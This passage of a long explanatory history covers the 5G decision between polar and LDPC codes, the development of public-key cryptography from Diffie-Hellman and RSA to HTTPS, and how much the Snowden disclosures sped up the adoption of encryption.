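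Each camp also supplied much of the evidence for its own candidate. According to *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容*, a Chinese blog post about Huawei's proposal, Huawei reported that a polar decoder with a list size of eight could meet a 16-microsecond limit at every block length, while Qualcomm reported that LDPC could meet the same limit. The companies also examined their rivals' codes. 3GPP's list of the Lisbon papers includes one from MediaTek on how much memory polar decoders need and one from Huawei on the complexity of LDPC decoders.

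The Lisbon meeting chose LDPC for long data blocks and left the choice for short ones open. The remaining decisions came at the meeting in Reno, Nevada, on 14–18 November. According to a participant's comment under 3G4G's *5g new radio nr architecture options* (2016), the Reno meeting agreed to use LDPC for broadband data and polar codes for the control channels, for both uplink and downlink. Turbo codes were not chosen for either use. The blog post on Huawei's proposal lists ZTE, Xiaomi and Oppo among the supporters of the document adopted at Reno. All three had backed LDPC for data in August, so some companies were evidently willing to support different codes for data and control.

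The split between LDPC and polar codes made technical sense. An LDPC decoder can work on many checks at once, which suits long blocks at high speed, while a polar decoder must decode bits in sequence. Control messages are short, so this causes little delay, and they need very low error rates, where polar codes do well. The split was also a good political settlement, because the main sponsors of each new code saw their code adopted.

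Huawei had a financial reason to push for polar codes, because a company with a patent on something that every phone must contain can charge a fee on every phone. Press accounts usually date its research on polar codes to about 2010, and press counts have since put it first among holders of polar-code patents. Its opponents also had a financial interest, since they had invested in LDPC and turbo codes. The effect of Huawei's interest on the vote is hard to measure. Arıkan's construction had been public since 2008, so later patents by others could cover only additions to it, such as ways of choosing positions or placing check bits.

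### How much of the theorem covers a control message

Arıkan's capacity theorem describes what happens as blocks grow without limit, but the basic polar codes in 5G are 32 to 1,024 bits long. Bioglio, Condo and Land (2018), in *Design of Polar Codes in 5G New Radio*, note that polarization is incomplete at practical lengths, so some data has to travel on positions that are still partly noisy.

The theorem also assumes that the designer picks the good positions for one known channel. Their ranking changes with block length and noise level, and a phone meets many combinations of the two. Calculating a new ranking each time would take too long, so 3GPP fixed a single order of reliability for every case, based on theoretical work and extensive simulation. A polar code's length must be a power of two, so the sender often leaves out some bits to fit the space available. If the receiver doesn't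 know the values of the dropped bits, an equal number of positions become useless. Dropping only bits whose values it already knows means freezing some positions that would usually be among the best.

Arıkan did prove one result that holds at every block length. The chance of a block error is at most the sum of a measure of unreliability over the data positions. The 2.7% figure for the 64-use example comes from this bound. But the bound applies to successive cancellation on a known channel, whereas 3GPP's comparisons used a list decoder with eight candidates as their baseline. Li, Xing and Shen (2017), in *Capacity-Achievability of Polar Codes and Precoded Polar Codes under List Decoding*, proved that polar codes also reach capacity with a list decoder and, under some conditions, with an added checksum. Their proof, published a year after the Reno meeting, also concerns the limit of long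 blocks.

So the theorem contributed the structure of the code and the idea of ranking positions, while simulations are the main evidence that a receiver will correctly decode a control message of, say, 60 bits. 5G encodes the smallest messages with a separate method instead of polar codes (ETSI, 2020).

### What made it fast

Timing helped a great deal. Mobile networks get a new generation about once a decade, and a code that billions of phones share is very hard to replace in between. Polar codes became competitive about four years before 3GPP chose the codes for 5G. If Tal and Vardy's decoder had appeared in 2018, polar codes would probably have had to wait for 6G. The same inertia now favors polar codes. 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026) gives LDPC and polar codes as the baseline for 6G.

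Polar codes also had a wealthy sponsor in Huawei, which made both phones and network equipment, owned a chip designer, and could pay for trials and send engineers to every standards meeting. Gallager's codes had no comparable backer in the 1960s.

Chips were no longer the obstacle they had been for Gallager. A list decoder that keeps 32 candidates needs roughly 700,000 basic steps to decode a 2,048-bit block, which is modest for a modern chip, and control messages need far fewer steps.

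Finally, hundreds of researchers were ready to work on the problem. After turbo codes, they knew how to analyse and build codes near capacity, and they already believed the goal was realistic. This is why Mori could borrow a tool from LDPC research within months, and why a serious weakness in the decoder lasted only about three or four years.

The eight-year figure starts from 2008, but Arıkan traced his ideas to much older work. He credited Reed-Muller codes, which date from 1954, with apparently introducing both the recursive construction and successive cancellation decoding. Reed-Muller and polar codes of the same length use rows from the same matrix. The Reed-Muller rule keeps the rows with the most 1s, whatever the channel, while Arıkan's keeps the rows that are most reliable on the channel in use. He showed that, at least with his decoder, the older rule gives unreliable codes on erasure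 channels as blocks get longer. He also traced part of the structure to a method of combining codes that Morris Plotkin published in 1960.

Arıkan's more immediate starting point was the cutoff rate, once thought to be the limit for practical decoding. Arıkan, who wrote his doctorate at MIT under Gallager in the 1980s, had been looking for ways to raise it by combining and splitting channels. The 2008 paper extended that work with a recursion that reaches channel capacity.

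The gap between Reed-Muller codes in 1954 and polar codes in 2008 lasted until someone had the idea of choosing the rows by reliability and proved that this choice reaches capacity. Computing power does not explain the delay, because on the erasure channel a person can rank the positions of a short code by hand, and the decoder is simple enough for old hardware. Counted from Reed-Muller codes, the lag to 3GPP's decision is 62 years.

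## How did public-key cryptography get from a 1976 paper to ordinary web traffic?

Encryption used to require both parties to share a secret key in advance. In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford showed how strangers could agree on a key over a line that someone else was tapping. Products based on this and related ideas went on sale in about 1980, and web browsers had public-key cryptography by the mid-1990s, but most web connections were still unencrypted in early 2013.

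### The key-distribution problem

Before 1976, people sent keys ahead by courier or registered mail. Diffie and Hellman thought it unrealistic to expect two businesses to postpone their first conversation until a key arrived. The number of keys was also a problem, because each pair of users needed its own. A network of n users has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a hundred users need 4,950 keys. Diffie (1988), in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, put the number for the North American telephone system at twenty million billion.

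A network can avoid this with a central office that shares one key with each user and issues a new key for every conversation. But anyone who broke into the office or obtained a court order could then read everyone's messages, and Diffie wanted users to depend on nobody outside the conversation.

The Diffie-Hellman exchange does without the office. With very small numbers, it works like this:

1. Alice and Bob publicly agree on a prime number, 23, and a base, 5.
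2. Alice picks a secret number, 6. She works out 5^6 = 15,625, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8.
3. Bob picks 15 as his secret and sends Alice the remainder of 5^15, which is 19.
4. Alice raises 19 to the power 6 and Bob raises 8 to the power 15. After dividing by 23, both have a remainder of 2, because both have in effect computed 5^(6×15).

The eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19. At this size she can list the remainders of the powers of 5 (5, 2, 10, 4, 20, 8) and see that 8 comes sixth, so Alice's secret is 6. Larger numbers make that search impractical. Diffie and Hellman calculated that with a 200-bit prime, each user needs at most 400 multiplications per step, while the best method they knew for recovering a secret needed about 10^30 operations.

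### What nobody has proved

The exchange depends on the hardness assumption that nobody can efficiently recover the secret exponent, a task called the discrete logarithm problem, and on the assumption that an eavesdropper has no shortcut that avoids logarithms. Diffie and Hellman could prove neither assumption. Nearly fifty years later, *Open questions* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai, 2024) still lists the existence of any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, as unproved. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai have no hope of a proof soon, since it would also settle P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

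The 1976 estimate of the work needed to compute discrete logarithms turned out to be far too high. By 1988 mathematicians had better algorithms, and the formula Diffie gives for their running time yields roughly 2 × 10^11 steps for a 200-bit prime, ignoring constants. Restoring the estimated 10^30 steps took a prime of about 1,000 bits, which requires users to do five times as many multiplications on numbers five times as long, or about 125 times the arithmetic.

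A scheme with stronger theoretical support already existed. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a Berkeley undergraduate, had proposed a key exchange in which Alice sends Bob a million small puzzles, each hiding a key, and Bob solves one at random. An eavesdropper has to solve about half of them. In Diffie's example, Alice and Bob need about three minutes and the eavesdropper needs 290 days on the same equipment. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai describe a version that is provably secure if one treats a scrambling function as perfectly random, but the attacker's work still grows only as the square of the users' work. That gap was too small for most purposes, so practical systems came to rely on schemes with a much larger gap and weaker proofs.

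Merkle and Hellman then based a system on the knapsack problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method for every case would also solve thousands of other problems thought to be intractable. But the receiver could decrypt only if each key was an easy case in disguise. Merkle offered $100 to anyone who could break the system, and in 1982 Adi Shamir found a way to undo the disguise. Merkle then offered $1,000 for breaking a version with several layers of disguise. Ernie Brickell won that prize in 1984 by breaking forty layers in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer. The knapsack problem may well be as hard in general as people thought, but that did not guarantee that the cases used as keys were hard.

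### RSA

The 1976 paper, *New Directions*, also described a more ambitious scheme than key exchange, in which each user has a pair of matching keys and makes one public. Anyone could encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key could decrypt it. Diffie and Hellman had no good way to build such a scheme and called the problem "still largely open". Their paper reached MIT that autumn, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman took up the problem there. Rivest (2026) writes in *On the growth of cryptography* that he and Shamir proposed many methods and Adleman broke most of them. In April 1977, five months after *New Directions* appeared, they circulated a method that survived, now known as RSA, as an MIT memo.

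In Diffie's toy example, Alice chooses the primes 17 and 31 and publishes their product, 527, and the exponent 7. To send her the message 2, Bob computes 2^7 = 128. Alice knows the factors, so she can calculate 16 × 30 = 480 and find 343, a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 7 and divided by 480. She raises 128 to the power 343, divides by 527, and gets a remainder of 2, which is Bob's message. An attacker who could factor 527 could do the same, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

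Alice can also use her secret exponent first. If she raises a message to the power 343, anyone can recover the message with the public exponent 7, and only she could have produced the result. This is a digital signature, and web security later came to depend on signatures as much as on encryption.

### The earlier discovery at GCHQ

Researchers at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had already discovered public-key encryption and key exchange in secret. Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, writes that the armed forces struggled to manage huge quantities of keys in the 1960s, but that everyone, himself included, thought secure communication without a shared secret was impossible. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report on a scheme in which the receiver of a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only the noisy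 version. The receiver needs no secret in advance because he takes part in the encryption.

James Ellis's proof, from January 1970, uses three gigantic look-up tables that anyone may own. The receiver picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x. The sender looks up x and the message in the second table and sends back the entry. The receiver looks up that entry and k in the third table, which is arranged to give the message. If the first two tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper can't work backwards to k or the message. Nobody could ever build such tables, so the proof showed only that the scheme was possible in principle.

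The construction took nearly four more years. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks wrote up essentially RSA, using the public product as the exponent. Malcolm Williamson followed in January 1974 with an exchange based on powers, which he later simplified into what is now called Diffie-Hellman.

GCHQ's work led to no public system. Ellis explains that cryptography is worth most to its owners when opponents know least about it, so professionals publish only within a closed community. GCHQ's customers were the government and the armed forces, which already had couriers and could keep paying for them. Secrecy also excluded outside engineers who might have made the method cheap and companies that might have sold it. Computing demands may have contributed as well, because RSA still took a lot of computation in 1980. Ellis declined to discuss specific applications, so some secret use is possible. According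 to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), GCHQ released Ellis's account on 1 December 1997, a couple of years after browsers began using the rediscovered versions.

### From RSA to working products

RSA was about a thousand times slower than the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the conventional cipher that the US government was adopting at the time. Designers therefore used RSA only once per conversation, to send a short DES key, and encrypted everything else with DES. Diffie thought for years that someone would find a public-key method fast enough to make this unnecessary, and later called that view a folly.

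Even one RSA operation per conversation needed special hardware. RSA's inventors built a circuit board that handled a hundred-digit modulus in about a twentieth of a second, but it was too expensive to sell. Their next design, a 40,000-transistor chip, never worked properly. The first working commercial RSA chips came from Cylink, a California company, in the mid-1980s.

The first users were organisations that could afford to protect a few important links. At the start of the 1980s, AT&T used exponential key exchange to protect the signalling on its telephone trunks, and Racal-Milgo sold a link encryptor with an RSA option. These products came about four years after the 1976 paper. The US National Security Agency (NSA) then replaced its secure telephone. It had fewer than 10,000 of the old model, which cost $12,000 or more each, and the office that issued their keys was so overloaded that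 callers got busy signals. The new model, which by all accounts used public-key methods, cost about $3,000, and deliveries began in November 1987.

### A definition that arrived after the products

None of the early schemes came with a precise definition of "secure", and toy RSA shows why that mattered. The message 2 always encrypts to 128, so an eavesdropper who suspects that Bob is sending either 2 or 3 can encrypt both with the public key and see which result matches his ciphertext. This attack doesn't require factoring, so longer keys don't prevent it.

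In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition of security that rules it out. In its usual modern form, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to say which one was encrypted. A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than guessing. Since the attacker can encrypt both messages herself and compare the results, encryption has to be random, so that the same message gives a different result each time.

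Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme encrypts one bit at a time. With the toy modulus 77 = 7 × 11, Bob does his arithmetic and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 77. To send a 0, he picks a random number and sends its square. To send a 1, he also multiplies the square by 76. If he picks 2, a 0 becomes 4 and a 1 becomes 73, and if he picks 3, they become 9 and 68. Alice knows the factor 7, so she divides what she receives by 7 and checks whether the remainder is 1, 2 or 4, the only remainders that squares leave. The encryptions of 0, 4 and 9, leave 4 and 2, while the encryptions of 1, 73 and 68, leave 3 and 5. For a large modulus, nobody knows how to tell the two kinds of number apart without the factors. Goldwasser and Micali gave a reduction, which is a proof that any successful attacker could be turned into a method for solving that problem.

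The usefulness of a reduction depends on the definition of security behind it. In the late 1970s, Michael Rabin produced a variant of RSA that is provably as hard to break as factoring, a result Diffie calls "a two-edged sword". The proof converts any machine that decrypts into a machine that factors. An attacker who can persuade the key's owner to decrypt a few numbers chosen by the attacker can therefore recover the secret key.

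The 1982 scheme was also too inefficient for everyday use, because it turned each bit of the message into a number hundreds of bits long. So browsers later used RSA with random padding added to the message. This kept the idea of randomness, but there was no proof that the combination met the definition. Similarly, the RSA paper offered a way to sign messages ten years before Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest published a formal definition of secure signatures in 1988.

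### What a browser needed

The key exchange between Alice and Bob has a gap that Diffie admits the early papers glossed over. Suppose Eve can change messages as well as read them. She picks the secret 3, computes 5^3 = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10, and sends 10 to Alice and to Bob in place of the numbers they sent each other. Alice now computes the key 6 and Bob computes the key 5. Eve can compute both keys, so she can decrypt each message, read it and re-encrypt it for the other side without Alice or Bob noticing.

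Loren Kohnfelder proposed the remedy in his 1978 MIT bachelor's thesis. A trusted party signs a message, called a certificate, confirming that a public key belongs to a given person. The signer never holds anyone's secret keys, which makes it a much less attractive target than the central office of a conventional network. A thief who steals its signing key can't use it to read recorded traffic. He has to forge certificates and intercept live conversations, which is more work and easier to detect.

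Certificates only work between strangers if everyone's software can read them, and an international format, X.509, appeared in 1988. Signing a whole document with RSA was slow, so signers needed an agreed method for first reducing it to a short fingerprint. Rivest published a popular method, MD5, in 1991. The US government adopted its own Digital Signature Standard in 1994, but by then Rivest's company was licensing RSA to software makers, and the web's certificates mostly used RSA.

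The web created demand for public-key cryptography. Online shops needed to take card numbers from buyers they had mostly never dealt with before, which was the situation Diffie and Hellman had described. Netscape, which made the leading browser, introduced the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) in about 1995, and in the same year Rivest's company spun off Verisign to issue certificates.

When a browser opens an SSL connection, the server sends its certificate, and the browser checks the signature using its built-in list of trusted signers. The browser then generates a random secret, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it over, and both sides derive ordinary cipher keys from it. The user needs to do nothing, except perhaps look for a padlock. By 18 or 19 years after the RSA memo, encryption was the default on pages that used SSL, but site owners still had to decide which pages those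 were.

### What held it back

MIT applied for a patent on RSA in December 1977, received it in September 1983 and kept it until 2000. Anyone in the United States needed a licence to use the method. This discouraged free software, but major products still used RSA. Lotus took a licence in 1987, and Apple, Netscape and Microsoft also became customers. The patent also gave investors a reason to fund a company whose business was persuading other firms to use cryptography.

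Export controls lasted longer and did more direct damage. Rivest recalls a 1977 attempt to use US arms-export regulations to discourage academic research. In the 1990s the same regulations treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so American firms shipped foreign customers a version of SSL with 40-bit keys. There are about a trillion such keys, few enough for a roomful of workstations to search in days. Foreign users therefore got the complete protocol, but with encryption that a determined student could break. The US government relaxed the rules in January 2000.

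The Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993, would have encrypted telephone calls while keeping a copy of every key for the authorities. Rivest treats its defeat as the point when the disputes over cryptography seemed to be over. The chip drew a lot of attention, but it concerned telephones more than web pages, and SSL did not appear until two years after the proposal.

These political and legal obstacles were all gone by the end of 2000, but most of the web stayed unencrypted for more than a decade afterwards. The obvious explanation for this later delay is that HTTPS, the web's ordinary protocol run over SSL or its successor TLS, cost money and slowed sites down. Naylor, Finamore and colleagues (2014) report in *The Cost of the "S" in HTTPS* that a certificate could cost up to $1,999 a year, and that the RSA arithmetic at the start of each connection limited how many visitors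 a server could handle. The opening exchange also adds two round trips between browser and server. When they loaded 500 popular sites with and without encryption, encryption added more than half a second to 40% of pages on fibre and to about 90% on 3G.

By 2010, encryption added little to a server's work. Google's engineers reported that year that it took less than 1% of the processor load on Gmail's user-facing machines after the switch to HTTPS. Encryption still added waiting time, but many site owners were probably avoiding it because of processing demands that had mostly disappeared, much as coding theorists had gone on treating Gallager's codes as impractical long after computers became fast enough to use them.

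The other difficulty was that the people who paid for encryption often weren't the ones who benefited. A shop had its own reasons to protect card numbers, but a newspaper gained very little by hiding its readers' choice of articles from their internet providers, and slower pages could drive visitors away. So sites tended to encrypt the checkout and the login form and leave the rest unencrypted.

### How much traffic was encrypted in early 2013

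Estimates of how much internet traffic was encrypted vary a lot with what is counted. TorrentFreak (2014) reports that SSL made up 2.29% of North American internet traffic at peak hours in early 2013, using figures from Sandvine, a Canadian company that sells equipment for managing broadband traffic. SiliconANGLE's *The Internet strikes back* (2014) gives the European figure as 1.47%. Both figures understate encryption, because Sandvine counted encrypted traffic from Facebook, YouTube and Twitter under those companies' names rather than as SSL. They also measure bytes across the whole internet, so one unencrypted film counts for more than thousands of encrypted logins.

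Counting connections gives a much higher share. Naylor and colleagues monitored about 25,000 homes served by a large European provider. The encrypted share of web connections there more than doubled in the two years to September 2014, when it reached 44%, so it was at most 22% in autumn 2012. Uploads were better protected, with HTTPS carrying 45.7% of uploaded web data at the same provider in April 2012.

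Use was already growing quickly before the first Snowden disclosures in June 2013. In May, TorrentFreak's *BitTorrent Accounts for 35% of All Upload Traffic, VPNs are Booming* reported that SSL traffic had more than doubled in a year, partly because more people were using virtual private networks. The European data also jump in April 2013, which Naylor and colleagues attribute to Facebook turning on HTTPS by default for all users.

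## How much did the Snowden disclosures speed up the use of encryption?

On 6 June 2013 the *Guardian* published the first of many reports on NSA surveillance, based on documents that the contractor Edward Snowden had copied. By about 2020 nearly all pages opened in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS. The leaks changed the plans of large companies and standards bodies within months, but they explain less of the growth in encrypted web pages than this timing suggests. That growth was fairly slow for two years after the leaks and became fast only after late 2015, when site owners could get certificates free and automatically from a project that had started before the leaks.

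### What the documents showed

*Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* (Farrell, Badii and colleagues) lists secret court orders, secret agreements to hand over metadata (who contacted whom, and when) and the tapping of communications lines. Encrypting a connection protects data against a tap but not against a court order, because the company that receives the order can already read the data. In late October 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA and GCHQ had tapped the private links between data centres at Google and Yahoo. Many users had encrypted connections to those companies, but their data then crossed the companies' own networks unencrypted. Slashdot's *10 Years After Snowden's First Leak, What Have We Learned?* quotes Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner, on how the government looked for "the few points in their global networks where data passed unencrypted".

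Intelligence agencies mostly seem to have bypassed the mathematics of encryption instead of breaking it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who helped reporters interpret the documents, wrote in September 2013 that the NSA probably could not break the encryption on his hard drive, but that the software's maker had probably weakened it on purpose. Reports that month also suggested that the agency had compromised a random-number standard, Dual_EC.

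Engineers had known that such surveillance was possible, but its scale surprised them. According to Farzaneh Badii's essay in the same collection, many had believed that widespread, habitual surveillance was too expensive to be practical. So the leaks mainly corrected the threat model. Site owners had been guarding against thieves who wanted card numbers and passwords, so they had encrypted only the pages that carried them, but an agency that records everything also learns from the unencrypted pages.

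### Four responses

Google approved a plan in 2012 to encrypt the links between its data centres, and sped it up in June 2013. Yahoo finished encrypting its own links by the end of March 2014. Both could move quickly because each company owned both ends of its links and needed nobody else's agreement.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, took about ten months to agree on a position. Farrell and colleagues describe informal meetings in Berlin in July 2013, a crowded session in Vancouver in November and a workshop in London the following spring with a waiting list. In May 2014 the IETF published RFC 7258, which calls pervasive monitoring "a technical attack that should be mitigated in the design of IETF protocols", where possible. Participants sent more than 1,000 emails about this short document in its final round of comments. Most agreed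 with the message, but some objected to making it part of the IETF's rules. The document contains no cryptography, but it gave later working groups a reason to work on privacy, for example in TLS 1.3, which hides more of a connection's opening messages, and in encrypting the look-ups that turn a site's name into a network address.

The third response, free certificates, was under way before the leaks. In 2012, Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan, Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and their colleagues were designing a protocol for issuing certificates automatically, while a team at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was planning a free certificate authority. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two groups joined forces in May 2013 and founded a non-profit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), that month. Its service, Let's Encrypt,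 issued its first certificate in September 2015 and opened to the public that December.

In 2015 the five largest certificate sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a single site. Money was only part of the problem, though, because one company had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate and had to repeat the work when it expired, and about 20% of trusted certificates lapsed before their owners renewed them. Let's Encrypt replaced this work with an exchange between two programs:

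1. Software on the web server asks for a certificate for, say, example.org.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random value.
3. The software puts that value at an agreed address on the site.
4. Let's Encrypt fetches it. Only someone who controls the site should be able to put it there, so Let's Encrypt signs the certificate.

The certificates last 90 days, which encourages owners to let the software renew them.

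The fourth response was end-to-end encryption in WhatsApp, where only the phones of the sender and receiver hold the keys. Neither a wiretap nor an order to the company can reveal the content of a message in transit. WhatsApp began adding this to its Android app in November 2014 and finished in April 2016, when it had more than a billion users. The method came from TextSecure, an app first released in 2010. It repeats the Diffie-Hellman exchange during a conversation so that a stolen key exposes few messages. Jan Koum, WhatsApp's co-founder, explained the decision partly by his childhood in the Soviet Union, so the leaks may have been only one motive. Users only had to update the app, whereas HTTPS needed action from the owners of millions of sites.

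### HTTPS from 2012 to 2025

The share of pages that browsers load over HTTPS is the best long record of default use:

| Date | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | about 30% | – |
| 2015 | 39% | 30–45% |
| August 2016 | 45.5% | – |
| Mid-2018 | 75% | – |
| 2019 | over 80% | 72–95% |
| About 2020 | around 80% | 95–99% |
| 2025 | around 80% | 95% on Windows, 84% on Linux |

The Firefox figures for 2013 and 2018 come from Increment (2018), and the one for 2016 comes from Linux Today's *Let's Encrypt* (2016). The other Firefox figures come from ISRG, which has an interest in the story. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) gives the 39%, ISRG (2019) gives the 80% for that year, and ISRG (2025) reports that the share has been flat since. The early and late Chrome figures come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), and their ranges cover different operating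 systems. Much of Chrome's remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Excluding that traffic, the encrypted share is nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac.

The two columns are not directly comparable. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 2017 only 0.7% of people using the standard version of Firefox had opted in to sending statistics. The paper also shows that the count depends on browsing habits. Someone who searches on Google and opens nine unencrypted results in new tabs has loaded 10% of pages over HTTPS, but the share rises to about 50% if they use the back button after each result, because every return to Google counts as another page load.

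### Did the leaks cause the rise?

Encryption was already spreading before the Snowden disclosures in June 2013, so a faster trend afterwards would be hard to distinguish from growth that was speeding up anyway. The Chrome and Firefox data that Felt and colleagues use start in 2014 and 2015, too late to compare the trends before and after. The closest substitute is Naylor and colleagues' data from a European internet provider, which show that the encrypted share of web connections was already rising before the leaks. An earlier study that Felt and colleagues cite found that the number of sites in the top million that served certificates rose by 23% between 2012 and 2013.

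The Firefox figures are more informative about what happened next. In late 2013, Firefox users loaded about 43 encrypted pages for every 100 unencrypted ones. That ratio grew by roughly 20% a year to 64 per 100 in late 2015, then by roughly 80% a year to 300 per 100 in mid-2018. Adoption curves are usually steepest in the middle, and using this ratio allows for that. The 2013 ratio is based on a rounded share of 30%, but even if the true share was 27%, growth in the first two years was well under half the later rate. The leaks could have had a delayed effect, since a large site can take years to convert, but the timing fits Let's Encrypt better.

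Let's Encrypt can't explain all of the growth in HTTPS either. Among 100 popular sites outside Google, the share using HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017, and the companies running them could easily afford $178. Felt and colleagues attribute this rise to growing public demand and to new browser features that work only over HTTPS. They credit growth among small sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace. These judgements are informed by their work on browsers, but the paper doesn't test them.

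Other causes fit some of the dates:

- **Search ranking.** In August 2014 Google began to favour HTTPS sites slightly in its search results, but it described this as a very lightweight signal.
- **Browser warnings.** Firefox and Chrome began warning about passwords on unencrypted pages in early 2017, too late to explain earlier growth. They may have contributed to the rise between 2017 and 2018.
- **Cheaper computation.** The fall in server costs by 2010 made it easier to respond to the leaks but does not explain why site owners moved when they did.
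- **Tampering by internet providers.** Verizon began inserting tracking labels into its customers' unencrypted traffic in 2012, and people noticed in 2014, as Techdirt's *Yes, Switching To HTTPS Is Important* (2015) recounts. This gave site owners a commercial reason to encrypt at about the same time as the leaks gave them a political one.

The effect of a government order is easier to isolate. In June 2015 the White House told federal agencies to move their public websites to HTTPS. 18F (2017), a technology team inside the US government, reported that encrypted sites went from a clear minority to a clear majority of executive-branch domains after the order, and that the government had overtaken the private sector. Private site operators had heard the same news about the NSA and could get the same free certificates, so the order probably caused much of the government's faster shift.

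Comparing countries gives rougher evidence. If public anger drove adoption, Germany should stand out, because reports that the NSA had monitored Angela Merkel's phone caused a political crisis there. In February 2017 German users of Chrome on Windows loaded 56% of pages over HTTPS, slightly less than Indian users at 58%. But of the 100 sites most popular in Germany, 27% used HTTPS by default, the highest share among the 13 countries that Felt and colleagues compared. The leaks may have contributed to that, though German sites could have been ahead before 2013. South Korean users loaded only 29% of pages over HTTPS, which shows how much depended on local conditions that had little to do with the leaks.

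The effect of the leaks is clearer outside the web. In 2013, most email travelled between mail servers unencrypted. Ten years later, more than 90% was encrypted, according to Farrell and colleagues. Search rankings and warnings about unencrypted web pages can't have caused this increase, because they don't apply to email.

Another possible sign of the disclosures' effect is the spread of forward secrecy. In the original SSL, the browser encrypts a secret with the server's RSA key, so an agency that stores the traffic and later obtains the server's long-term private key can read all of it. Forward secrecy prevents this by using a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange for each connection, with the long-term key used only to sign the server's half. In 2012 more than 80% of observed connections used the older RSA method, but by summer 2014 an elliptic-curve version of Diffie-Hellman had become more common.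 Worry about stored traffic would explain the switch, but so would Heartbleed, a bug disclosed in April 2014 that could leak a server's private key. *Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018) links some changes in TLS since 2012 to the timing of particular attacks.

The switch did not always give full protection, because many servers reused secret values or kept session keys for later to save computation and waiting time. Springall, Durumeric and Halderman found that at 38% of the HTTPS sites among the top million, someone who broke into the server a day after a connection could still decrypt it.

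No study seems to have separated the effect of the leaks on the web from these other causes. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) looked for attributes associated with HTTPS among the top million sites in August 2017. Comparing sites at one date can show which kinds adopted HTTPS, but it can't measure the effect of news that reached all of them four years earlier. Badii thinks the leaks' effects on human rights are very hard to measure, but concludes that the leaks helped settle some technical hesitations sooner and were not the sole cause of the new protocols. That seems right for the web too. The leaks probably deserve much of the credit for encrypted data-centre links and RFC 7258, and a smaller, unknown share of the credit for the rise in HTTPS.

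### Rogaway's criticism of cryptographers

In December 2015 Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, told a conference of his colleagues that the leaks had exposed their field's failure to achieve what he considered its most basic aim, secure communication. He argued in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway 2015) that ordinary people had almost no privacy when they communicated electronically. He blamed a culture that treats cryptography as a set of politically neutral puzzles, and asked for a joint effort to develop better means of resisting mass surveillance.

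Rogaway says that most cryptographers disagreed with him and felt that the disclosures did not implicate them. The best case for their view is that the mathematics was ready and others had failed to use it. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, blames technical complexity and bad economic incentives for the slow spread of encryption that already existed. Rogaway also quotes the literary theorist Stanley Fish, who holds that academics should interpret the world and leave changing it to others. Rogaway replies that scientists and engineers change the world whether they intend to or not.

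The history of Let's Encrypt supports both sides. The main things missing were software and an organisation to run it, as Rogaway's critics would expect. But Halderman's university group helped supply both, so academics could work on deployment when they chose to. Theorists also contributed by formally verifying the certificate protocol. They found subtle weaknesses in how it authenticated messages, and the next version fixed them.

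Rogaway's case is stronger on metadata. An eavesdropper on an HTTPS connection can still see how much data passes and often the name of the site, and metadata collection was one of the practices Snowden exposed. In 1981, David Chaum described how to hide who is writing to whom by passing messages in shuffled batches through a chain of relays. Waiting for a batch adds delay, and no major messaging service made the method its default after 2013.

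The leaks prompted some new theory. In 2014 Rogaway and two colleagues published definitions of security against an agency that secretly replaces encryption software with a version that leaks keys, a threat that other researchers had studied since the 1990s. But the protections that reached ordinary users relied mainly on Diffie and Hellman's key exchange from 1976, digital signatures from 1977 and certificates from 1978. The sudden demand sped up adoption of methods that already worked and needed little computation, but did much less to spread protection that was still slow or awkward to use.

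## What do standards bodies add to a published scheme?

The encryption that spread after 2013 used mathematics from the 1970s. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms efficiently, which would break both RSA and the Diffie-Hellman exchange. No such machine exists yet, but an eavesdropper can store traffic now and decrypt it when one does. A standards body ran the search for replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, in public, so the errors and delays are on record.

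### From Ajtai to learning with errors

Merkle and Hellman's knapsack system failed because its keys were easy cases of a problem that is hard in general. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai of IBM ruled out this kind of failure for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. He proved that anyone who could solve randomly chosen instances of one such problem could also solve the hardest instances of a related one. Random keys are therefore safe as long as the related problem is hard in the worst case, which nobody has proved. Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork built an encryption scheme on this idea in 1997, but its keys were far too large to use.

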